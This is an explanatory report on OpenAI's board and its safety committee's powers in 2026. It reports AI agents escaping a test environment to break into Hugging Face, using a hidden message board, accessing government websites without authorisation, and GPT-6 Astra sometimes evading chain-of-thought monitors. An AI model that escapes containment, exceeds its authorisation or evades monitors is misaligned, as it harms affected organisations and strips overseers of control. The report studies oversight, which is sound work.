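David Vélez, founder of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the American financial company BNY, joined the board on 21 July 2026. The OpenAI Foundation cited their experience in finance, technology, governance and philanthropy. Vince had been chief risk officer at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, but the Foundation did not claim that either man had expertise in AI safety. Press reports, including *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026), connected the appointments with OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public, possibly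 in 2027.

OpenAI also disclosed that day that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The timing was probably a coincidence, since boards usually spend months recruiting directors. But it meant that OpenAI's newest directors were bankers when many people began asking who was overseeing its safety work.

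### The boards of 2023 and 2026

The table compares the board that dismissed Altman with the OpenAI Foundation's board after Christiano joined in September 2026.

| | November 2023, before the dismissal | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of directors | 6 | 11 |
| OpenAI executives | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | Altman |
| AI safety or AI policy research | Toner | Kolter, Christiano |
| Technology business | McCauley, D'Angelo | Taylor, D'Angelo |
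| Finance | None | Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince |
| Law, medicine or the military | None | Seligman, Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone |
| Outside directors with business ties to OpenAI or its market | D'Angelo | Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince |

The newer board is more independent of OpenAI's management, since executives held half the seats in 2023 and now hold one of eleven. But it is less independent of the companies that buy from OpenAI or sell to it. The 2026 names in the last row come from Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report by staff of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. It counts six of the ten directors then serving as having commercial ties: the five in the table and Altman.

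Some of these ties are much stronger than others. Taylor's chatbot company, Sierra, depends on OpenAI's technology, and D'Angelo's Quora is a major customer. Ogunlesi's fund is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Nubank and BNY are also customers, but both are large financial companies with many other suppliers, and Vince's judgement seems very unlikely to depend on BNY's contract with OpenAI.

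Some ties are personal investments. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics published on the first anniversary of the restructuring, describes a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares. The scorecard also puts Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion in total.

OpenAI's *Our structure*, however, called every director except Altman independent in mid-2026, before the bankers arrived. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires most directors of OpenAI Group, the business, to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, or have any relationship that could compromise their judgement. But the memorandum lets OpenAI Group's own board decide whether a relationship is a problem.

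Whether a majority of OpenAI Group's board is independent depends on the test. Only Altman, of the nine directors, works for the company, so eight pass if only employment counts. If every commercial tie on the critics' list counts as well, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman pass, which is short of a majority. Not For Private Gain accepts that OpenAI meets the requirement on a narrow definition, and asks it to publish the standard it uses and the names of the directors it considers independent. Publishing these would be more useful than another count of ties, because outsiders cannot currently tell whether the board examined Taylor's position closely.

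### A second director outside the business

The same people fill most of the seats on the boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and its business, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit's main power over the business is to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors. When the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025 (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*), Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on OpenAI Group's board. In a vote to remove an OpenAI Group director, all the other nonprofit directors would have been deciding whether to remove themselves or a colleague.

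Directors who sit on both boards must also take annual training on their duties to each, so that they put the mission ahead of private interests. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, which is slightly odd because these directors are supposed to supervise OpenAI Group.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California asked for a modest change. Within a year, the nonprofit's board had to include at least two directors, Kolter and one other, who did not serve on OpenAI Group's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the committee's chair. "Current" more naturally means somebody who is a director when the year ends, and OpenAI's critics have read it that way too. It could also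 mean that somebody already on the board in 2025 had to give up a seat at OpenAI Group.

Ten months passed without an appointment that met the condition. Vélez and Vince could have met it in July, but each joined both boards, which increased the number of overlapping directors from seven to nine. In early September, Not For Private Gain urged OpenAI to promptly name a second nonprofit-only director who could oversee safety as well as grantmaking.

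On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher and former Anthropic trustee, to its board and its safety committee. He is only an observer at OpenAI Group. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards, which would have left the condition unmet, but the Foundation stated clearly in its announcement that he was not.

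OpenAI had seven weeks (49 days) to spare, although *OpenAI Report Card* puts it at about six. The scorecard accepts that Christiano's appointment met the condition but calls it last-minute and "the bare minimum". It also says the timing looks more like a "PR move" than good governance, because public anger about the Hugging Face attack was still high. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch report, also notes that the appointment came amid renewed scrutiny of OpenAI's safety procedures. It adds that a researcher at Anthropic had resigned the day before in protest at what he considered irresponsible AI development.

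OpenAI said it chose Christiano for his knowledge and independence, citing his alignment research and government work. It said he took seriously the possibility that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". It argued that people ready to challenge prevailing assumptions would make the board stronger. It also said the appointment built on its commitments to the two attorneys general, but did not mention the approaching deadline.

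The critics are right that OpenAI had to appoint somebody, and "bare minimum" is a fair description of the number of directors it added. The deadline would have forced a decision by 28 October even if the Hugging Face attack had never happened, so the appointment alone is poor evidence that OpenAI's attitude had changed. But OpenAI did more than the minimum in its choice of person, because the agreements did not require the new director to know anything about AI safety. It could have asked Seligman or Desmond-Hellmann to give up her seat at OpenAI Group, or appointed a third banker to the nonprofit's board alone. Instead it chose a specialist who said publicly on joining that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risks acceptable.

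The attack may have influenced whom OpenAI chose, and the deadline may have determined only when it chose him. A company under pressure over safety has good reason to want a respected safety researcher on its board for his advice and his reputation, and nobody outside the company can say how much each mattered.

The scorecard's criticism about numbers is harder to answer. Before the July appointments, one of the nonprofit's eight directors had no seat on OpenAI Group's board. Since September, two of eleven have had none, a slightly larger share. To have the nonprofit remove an OpenAI Group director, Kolter and Christiano would need at least four votes from nonprofit directors who also sit on that board.

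## What powers does OpenAI's safety committee have?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards before a model's release, and it can stop the release. It had neither power when it began in 2024 as an advisory group that included Altman. The committee has more direct power over OpenAI's models than the full board does, and Kolter and Christiano need fewer allies on it than on the board.

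### From advice to oversight

OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024, with Taylor as chair. The board gave it 90 days to review the company's safety processes and recommend changes, and the full board would decide which to adopt (OpenAI, 2024). Altman and five company experts held six of the nine original seats, so most members were reviewing their own work.

The board adopted the recommendations that September, including one to change the committee itself. Altman, Taylor and the staff experts left, and Kolter became chair of a group of four outside directors, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), management would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases and report to it on how models behaved after release. The committee would also approve the framework OpenAI used to judge its launches.

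OpenAI's board gave the safety committee new powers in a written consent dated 15 September 2024, including the power to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns. But OpenAI's announcement gave this authority to the committee "along with the full board", so it was unclear whether the committee could delay a launch alone. The board could presumably also have taken the new powers back in the same way it granted them.

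### What the restructuring agreements added

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit as a minority stockholder with no control over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a revised version, in return for what critics count as 20 concessions. A memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General's Office (2025) contains the concessions OpenAI made to California, and the Delaware Department of Justice secured a closely matching set.

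Both agreements keep the committee within the nonprofit, so OpenAI Group's directors and stockholders cannot appoint or dismiss committee members. In their committee role, members owe their duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

OpenAI Group's own directors must also consider only that mission when they deal with safety and security. On other matters, they balance it against stockholders' interests. The rule is in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, and expressly covers the committee's decisions. It mainly protects cautious directors. If halting a release cost the company billions, a stockholder who sued would have to argue that the directors should have considered stockholders' interests, which the certificate forbids. Not For Private Gain welcomes the rule in its *Statement on OpenAI's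 Restructuring* (2025), but regrets that it does not explicitly cover other decisions where money and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

The memorandum's third term required OpenAI Group and the nonprofit to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Since the restructuring, the nonprofit no longer manages the business directly, so its committee needs some legal basis for binding a separate company.

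An approval right is stronger than a power to halt because it blocks a model's release until the committee agrees, whereas under a power to halt the release goes ahead unless the members act in time. The memorandum provides for both, but the approval right must be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and under that practice the committee's silence may have counted as approval.

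The committee may also halt a release that OpenAI's rules would permit. The company's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as in hacking or biology, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model can test below a threshold because it is harmless, or because the tests failed to reveal what it can do. Without this power, management could answer the committee's concerns by pointing to the test score.

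The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and may not be a director of OpenAI Group. Kolter has observer rights because he is chair, and they would pass to his successor. They cover meetings of OpenAI Group's full board and its committees, and all the papers its directors regularly get. The memorandum names Kolter as chair only at the moment of the restructuring, so the nonprofit's board could later choose someone else who met the same condition, as Christiano has since September 2026.

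According to Fortune (2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He seems to be right about what the agreements contain, but OpenAI can no longer lawfully withdraw those powers on its own. It must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

### Following a model to its release

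Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in other people's software. Staff test it first, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether it has crossed a threshold and what safeguards it needs. No published term requires OpenAI to tell the committee about each test. Members may hear of a problem through their regular contact with the safety teams. They may also hear of it on OpenAI Group's board, where each is a director or an observer, but only if executives bring it up.

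The committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their deployment. This may already allow it to insist on a more secure test environment long before launch, but on a narrower reading it has a say only over the release. That could be too late for a model that can hack, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

After the Safety Advisory Group makes its recommendation, Altman or his designee decides whether the model is safe enough to release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The committee reviews that decision and, if necessary, intervenes.

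The company's leaders brief the committee on test results before a major release, which is when the published terms most clearly promise it information. Members can also look beyond the briefing, because OpenAI Group must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research and model access it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. For example, Kolter could ask for engineers to repeat the hacking tests under harsher conditions, but if OpenAI Group refused, he would need the support of the nonprofit's board.

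The committee can then allow the release, halt it, or set conditions, such as limiting the model's hacking abilities to vetted users. OpenAI has not published the committee's voting rules. Christiano's arrival should have brought it to five members, if the other four have stayed. If a simple majority decides, he and Kolter need a third vote from D'Angelo, Nakasone or Seligman, all of whom also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

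Under the agreements, neither Altman nor OpenAI Group's board can overrule a halt. However, a board can normally replace the members of its committees, and nothing in California's memorandum prevents the nonprofit's board from doing so. The six directors outside the committee, including Altman, could outvote its five members if all six agreed. California has a right to advance notice of changes to the committee's authority, but that provision does not mention its membership. Delaware's right to notice of "significant changes in corporate governance" might cover replacing the whole committee.

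Stockholders have much less influence over a halt. According to Not For Private Gain, they can remove directors of OpenAI Group by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. With nine directors, that means three a year. The nonprofit owns about 26% of the company, so if every share carries one vote and the nonprofit opposes a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. A committee member removed from OpenAI Group's board would still stay on the nonprofit's board and on the committee.

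### Nine directors on both boards

*OpenAI Report Card* reports that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sat on both boards in November 2026, including all six who could replace the committee's members. If the committee blocked an important product, its members would therefore keep their seats only if those six directors, who also had to answer for the company's results, chose not to replace them.

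Not For Private Gain argues that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss OpenAI Group's board becomes "effectively meaningless" for protecting the mission. The power would then mainly strengthen the directors against large stockholders such as Microsoft. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, thinks the agreements protect the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals would have. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

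On safety questions, the law limits the conflict because directors may consider only the mission, whichever board they are acting on. But it is difficult to decide which questions count as safety questions. How fast OpenAI trains its next model, for example, affects both safety and revenue, and a director who calls it a business matter may weigh the revenue. In practice, directors who have approved a sales plan at one meeting also cannot easily disregard it at the next.

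The advantage of the overlap is that people who sit on OpenAI Group's board should learn about its plans earlier and in more detail. The directors of 2023 knew too little about the company they were overseeing. However, observers such as Kolter and Christiano already get much of the same benefit without taking on a second set of duties.

The nonprofit would face financial pressure even without the overlap. Not For Private Gain valued the nonprofit's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. The nonprofit also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The money would go to the nonprofit, not its directors, but even a director who cares only about charitable work has a reason to want the company to grow fast. The critics warned in their 2025 statement that this incentive could bias the committee's decisions about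 releases.

### What OpenAI has not published

The approval contract, the agreement on staff and services, and the board's written consent of September 2024 are all unpublished, although the memorandum relies on the consent to define the committee's authority. OpenAI had to give Bonta's office the approval contract and must send it any material amendments, so the office should know much more than the public does. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain could not tell from public information whether the contract was still in place.

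OpenAI has also not explained what it means by "safety and security". Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-wrote both of the critics' reports, said in *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, a November 2025 interview with the podcast *80,000 Hours*, that there was at least an argument that the committee decides for itself what falls within its remit. If that argument is right, the committee could claim a say over the pace of training or a contract with the Pentagon. The phrase about "current practice" suggests a narrower remit, since the practice OpenAI had described publicly was mostly reviewing major releases. Both readings fit the published text, and OpenAI could settle much of the question by releasing the contract's wording.

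In early September 2026, the latest version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still dated from April 2025, before the restructuring, and did not mention the committee's power to require safeguards. An employee who followed it would learn that the chief executive decides on releases, but not that the nonprofit's committee can impose conditions. OpenAI had said in August that it would update the framework.

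### How the attorneys general can enforce the terms

The attorneys general can sue over a breach of the agreements or under charity law. California's memorandum sends disputes over the agreements to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Under charity law, Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Whitmer explained that Jennings could sue the nonprofit's directors for breach of fiduciary duty if she thought they were failing to oversee safety. She could bring such a suit if the board replaced the committee's members so that a profitable launch could go ahead, but she would have to prove that motive.

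The attorneys general depend heavily on OpenAI to find out about such a breach. California's memorandum provides for meetings twice a year with members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee and every quarter with OpenAI Group's senior staff, but it does not require meetings with the safety committee. The nonprofit must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission or a cut in its own special rights. California may hire experts to examine these transactions at the nonprofit's expense. The notice period gives Bonta time to go to court, but it does not give him a veto.

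The memorandum sets no fines or automatic penalties, so a court would have to decide the consequences of a breach. Stockholders who care about the mission could also try to sue on the company's behalf, but Whitmer knew of no reported case in which anyone had enforced a public benefit corporation's mission that way. He thought the clear wording on safety improved the odds.

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which also apply to companies that have never signed an agreement with him. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight.

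The suit also raises doubts about how well the state can obtain information. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. No court has tested the allegations, but if they are true, regular meetings have not been enough to keep the attorney general informed.

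### What might change after a share offering

*42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a public offering by mid-June 2026. California's memorandum has no clause about a public offering, but it ends only by mutual consent, so its terms should continue to bind OpenAI after the shares begin trading.

The nonprofit should also keep its control over OpenAI Group's board, because that control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and not from its 26% stake. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the nonprofit could sell the whole stake and still control the board. With some exceptions, OpenAI Group also needs the nonprofit's written approval before it creates other stock that can vote for directors. Only the nonprofit's own board can decide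 to give up the Class N shares.

But an offering could make it easier to remove directors against the nonprofit's wishes. New shares would dilute its 26% stake, and it may sell some of its own shares to pay for its charitable work. Removing a director takes two-thirds of the total vote, so if the nonprofit objects, about nine-tenths of the other owners' votes are now needed. If the nonprofit sold all its shares, two-thirds of stockholders' votes would be enough, though it would still choose the replacement.

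The committee's approval right is less certain to last because it depends on the unpublished contract. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm, in its first annual report on the mission, that the committee's contractual rights will survive a public offering. If the contract weakened those rights when the company went public, it would conflict with OpenAI's promise that the committee will keep its authority to halt releases. Bonta's office can check for such a term now, but investors and the public may have to wait for OpenAI's registration statement.

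## What has OpenAI's safety committee done with its powers?

By May 2026, OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and its requests for more data had delayed other models. The public knows this mainly from two pages of a trial transcript. Since then, OpenAI's models have broken into another company's systems, and OpenAI has released its most capable model so far, held back the next version and paused training twice. In its main public statements on these events, OpenAI has mentioned the committee only when discussing the break-in.

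### Two formal requests

In an interview published in November 2025, Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. He said it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". His concerns included that a model could help someone design a biological weapon, an agent could read malicious text online and leak data, or a chatbot could harm its users' mental health.

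Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted in *Not For Private Gain* (2026), the critics' report by Tyler Whitmer, Nathan Calvin and three colleagues. He added that the committee had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also caused delays. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported the same number of formal requests in their live blog of the trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

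Neither account names the models or gives the dates, reasons or lengths of the delays. The committee gained its power to delay releases in September 2024, so it made the two requests within about 20 months. Outsiders can't tell whether that is a lot, because a request could mean a three-day wait for a missing test result or a two-month wait for a new safeguard. They also don't know how the committee handled disputed launches. Some critics claim that OpenAI broke California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early 2026, but the public doesn't know whether the committee delayed that model or let it through without comment.

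The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. A committee can hold up a launch without openly opposing it by asking for more data before finishing its review. Managers then have a reason to bring better evidence next time.

Kolter also testified that the company had not pushed back. Managers may respect the committee's judgement, or the committee may have asked only for things they were willing to give. The 2023 board discovered the limits of its power only when it acted against the wishes of the staff and Microsoft, and Kolter described no similar conflict. He was a witness for OpenAI, so he had some reason to present the committee as effective. But he gave a specific number under oath, and the company's records could show if it was wrong.

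Kolter told the court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. According to Lopatto and Field, he described a safety systems team that builds guardrails and runs evaluations, a preparedness team that deals with the Preparedness Framework, an alignment team, a team that writes rules for how models should behave, and others that carry out investigations. Musk's side had made an issue of OpenAI closing its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people, and its AGI readiness team. Kolter said other teams were doing some of that research.

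These teams changed again within weeks. *OpenAI Report Card* claims that OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team just before the Hugging Face attack in July, although it cites only a careers website for this. *Not For Private Gain* reports that the head of safety systems also announced his departure days before the attack. If both reports are right, the committee was losing some of the people it relied on for information about dangerous capabilities just as those capabilities became a practical problem.

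### The Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face attack began in internal testing. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the model involved was a research prototype it had never intended to release, so a review shortly before release would never have covered it. Kolter testified about delays to models awaiting release, so the known uses of the committee's power are little guide to how it supervises internal testing. The committee's remit includes model development, but no public evidence shows whether it had ever looked into how OpenAI ran its hacking tests.

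OpenAI staff had several chances to alert the committee before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message on the agents' improvised message board to 12 May, the day Kolter testified. In late May, an internal team saw activity on the board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to *Not For Private Gain*. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and three days later OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations.

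OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the crash did not know about the message board, so they could not have told the committee about it. Kolter's committee might still have heard of it from the team that noticed it in May, but the critics could not establish whether anyone had told its members about the earlier failures. OpenAI has not answered this question in its main account, and Kolter has apparently not commented on it publicly.

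Outside directors could have asked in advance which dangerous tests ran without monitoring, though it would be unreasonable to expect them to approve every restart of an internal test. OpenAI had publicly stressed the value of chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on the evaluations that led to the attack. It later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The lack of monitoring was a gap in the company's procedures, which the committee exists to review. Either the committee didn't find the gap, or it did and OpenAI had not closed it by July.

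The committee's role after the attack is better documented. On 21 July OpenAI said it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new controls that were slowing its research. It also said the committee would oversee the company's review of what had happened, and a spokesperson repeated this to Fortune (2026) three days later. On 28 July OpenAI said it would go through the completed review with the committee and the internal Safety Advisory Group.

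OpenAI did not explain what this oversight involved. The committee could have set the questions and interviewed staff, or only received progress reports. After the 2023 crisis, a board committee hired WilmerHale to investigate, but in July 2026 the company itself seems to have led the investigation, with help from the security firm CrowdStrike. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the models' behaviour and published their own findings. The arrangement brought in expertise but left managers largely in charge of examining their own mistakes, so it mattered how closely the committee supervised them.

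OpenAI did not mention the committee in its main account of 26 August. It promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, and on who may stop a training or evaluation run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That decision clearly belongs with engineers. The decision to restart dangerous tests after a serious incident can be made more slowly, and the committee could reasonably vote on it, but OpenAI did not say whether the committee would.

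### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the attack, including some for its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking under the Preparedness Framework. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release, and Astra came out two days later.

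OpenAI did not mention the committee in that announcement or in its safety summary for the launch. Given its right of approval, the committee presumably reviewed Astra and allowed the release. If so, Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman made the decision without Christiano, who had not yet joined.

The published test results show how difficult the decision would have been. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of improper requests for help with hacking in tests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

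But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. A cautious committee might still have asked for more time, since a lack of monitoring had contributed to the July attack.

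The Preparedness Framework gave the committee little guidance. OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it designated Astra as Critical without doing so, and the existing version did not specify the safeguards such a model would need. *Not For Private Gain* adds that the framework called for halting further development once a model reached that level. The critics complained that OpenAI was improvising safeguards instead of following standards set in advance.

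The committee shares some responsibility for this, because approving the framework has been one of its jobs since 2024. It may have privately agreed on interim standards for Astra. If it did not, OpenAI judged its most dangerous release so far by rules the company wrote while preparing the launch.

OpenAI pointed to a different outside check, by the US government. Brockman told reporters that the government had reported nothing to change in Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). The government's scheme is voluntary, the article notes, and expressly does not amount to clearance before release. The safety committee, by contrast, had the power to stop the launch.

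### GPT-6.1 Astra and the second pause

In late September OpenAI paused training again, this time for its most advanced models. It had just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. On 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra for now. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers.

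According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the model was more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and telling them what it had done. Neither report mentions the committee, which Christiano had joined by then.

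The committee may have had nothing to do, since there is no release to halt if managers hold a model back themselves. Managers may have expected the committee to refuse approval, which would be a sign of its influence, or Jain's team may have reached its conclusion without considering the committee at all. Alternatively, members may have pressed for the delay in private, as Kolter's testimony suggests they had done with earlier models, and left OpenAI to announce it.

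OpenAI's silence about the committee is weak evidence that the committee was not behind the September decisions. In July the company named the committee to show that someone outside management was supervising the review, and it had a similar reason to do so in September. But Kolter had already said that the committee's proceedings were confidential, and OpenAI may treat the committee's views on a particular model differently from its oversight of an investigation.

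OpenAI also had other reasons for caution. The announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when companies were under pressure over their models' behaviour. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman and Brockman published an essay with OpenAI on 30 November that presented the September pause as the company's own decision and said it had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

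Helen Toner, the director who lost her seat in 2023, called the delay "a good decision on their part" in an interview in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She was less sure that the public could rely on such decisions. All the leading companies say they want to develop AI properly, she said, but each has competitors close behind it. The safety committee is supposed to be free of that pressure, so it would be useful to know whether the committee asked for the delay or only heard about it.

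### Part-time members and borrowed staff

The committee's members all serve part-time. Kolter also runs a university department, and D'Angelo heads a technology company. When the restructuring agreements appeared in 2025, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. He warned that the commitments might also have no practical effect.

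Ten months later, Calvin and his co-authors found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. According to *Not For Private Gain*, the nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. The hires it had announced were for grantmaking and general operations, and it still had no chief executive.

The critics also objected to Bret Taylor's testimony at the trial. Asked whether the nonprofit employed people for AI safety research, he replied that OpenAI Group is the part that "does AI research and ensures safety", and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Taylor was answering a question about research, which the critics accept the nonprofit was not designed to do. But he chairs both boards, and he didn't mention the nonprofit's job of checking whether the business ensures safety.

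OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the criticism about staffing. Its best answer would probably be that the restructuring agreements let the committee draw on the company's 200 or so safety employees. That should be enough when members want an experiment repeated. This access is less useful for finding problems that managers have missed or would rather not raise, because the employees work for the managers the committee is supposed to check. An OpenAI team noticed the message board in May, but what it knew did not reach even the leaders handling the July crash.

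A few employees who reported to Kolter could check the company's safety work by reading incident reports and investigating unexplained events, much as internal auditors check its accounts. They would not need to match the company's research teams in size.

*OpenAI Report Card* goes further than the evidence allows when it says the committee "technically exists on paper". Kolter's testimony indicates that the committee has delayed models, and OpenAI's July statements indicate that it received regular briefings. *Not For Private Gain* is more careful, rating OpenAI as compliant with the term that lets the committee require safeguards and halt releases, and as potentially noncompliant with the term on staff and resources.

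The committee may soon have better sources of information. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside evaluators, who will work inside the company with access to some of the same models, code, data and staff as its own researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

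OpenAI said the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, which also calls for a board committee that hears from outside auditors. Kolter's committee will depend less on management to learn what happens during training if the evaluators report to it directly, but the benefit will be smaller if their findings reach it only through management.

### California's allegations

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack raises further questions about what the committee knew. The Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experimental tests were strictly controlled and constantly overseen, but then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies and having a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

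One allegation is that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during testing. OpenAI acknowledges that it ran the hacking evaluation without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, and says it did so to measure the models' full abilities. Companies have good reason to run such tests, since they cannot choose suitable safeguards without knowing what a model can do. The dispute is about whether OpenAI contained and monitored the tests properly.

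According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's opening pages do not define a loss of control or describe how serious the cases were, so some may have been minor. In July OpenAI had said it knew of no other activity as severe or extensive as the attack on Hugging Face, and both statements could be true. But if the number is right, the committee should have had many chances to learn that OpenAI's containment was unreliable.

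The complaint refers to the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group together as "OpenAI", so the state accuses the nonprofit of the same failures as the business it was supposed to supervise. The complaint's opening pages do not mention the committee or accuse any of its members of wrongdoing.

When Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI before the lawsuit, a company spokesperson told CBS News that OpenAI had strengthened safeguards across its research systems, continued a broader review of its models' activity, notified affected organisations and published its findings. The spokesperson did not describe the committee's part in this work. The case could eventually bring the committee's records into court. Kolter disclosed the two formal requests as a witness in Musk's lawsuit, about six months after he had declined to discuss such matters with a reporter.

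### The annual report on the mission

The restructuring agreements require OpenAI Group to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which OpenAI could also use to explain what the committee does. No report seems to have appeared by the end of November 2026. If the first was due within a year of the restructuring, it is about a month late, though OpenAI might argue that it could only report on its first full year after that year ended.

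*Not For Private Gain* asks OpenAI to use the report to explain when and how the committee has delayed models or required safeguards. It also asks what part the committee played in the decisions before the Hugging Face attack, how its members heard about earlier incidents, and whether they reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It asks for specific figures on resources that outsiders can compare from year to year.

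Some of this information is sensitive. A detailed account of how agents escaped could help someone repeat the attack, and employees may speak less openly to the committee if they expect to read their words in a public report. Neither concern would prevent OpenAI from publishing how many people work for the committee. It could also name the two models that, as of May 2026, the committee had formally asked it to delay, and say how long each delay lasted and what changed before the model's release.

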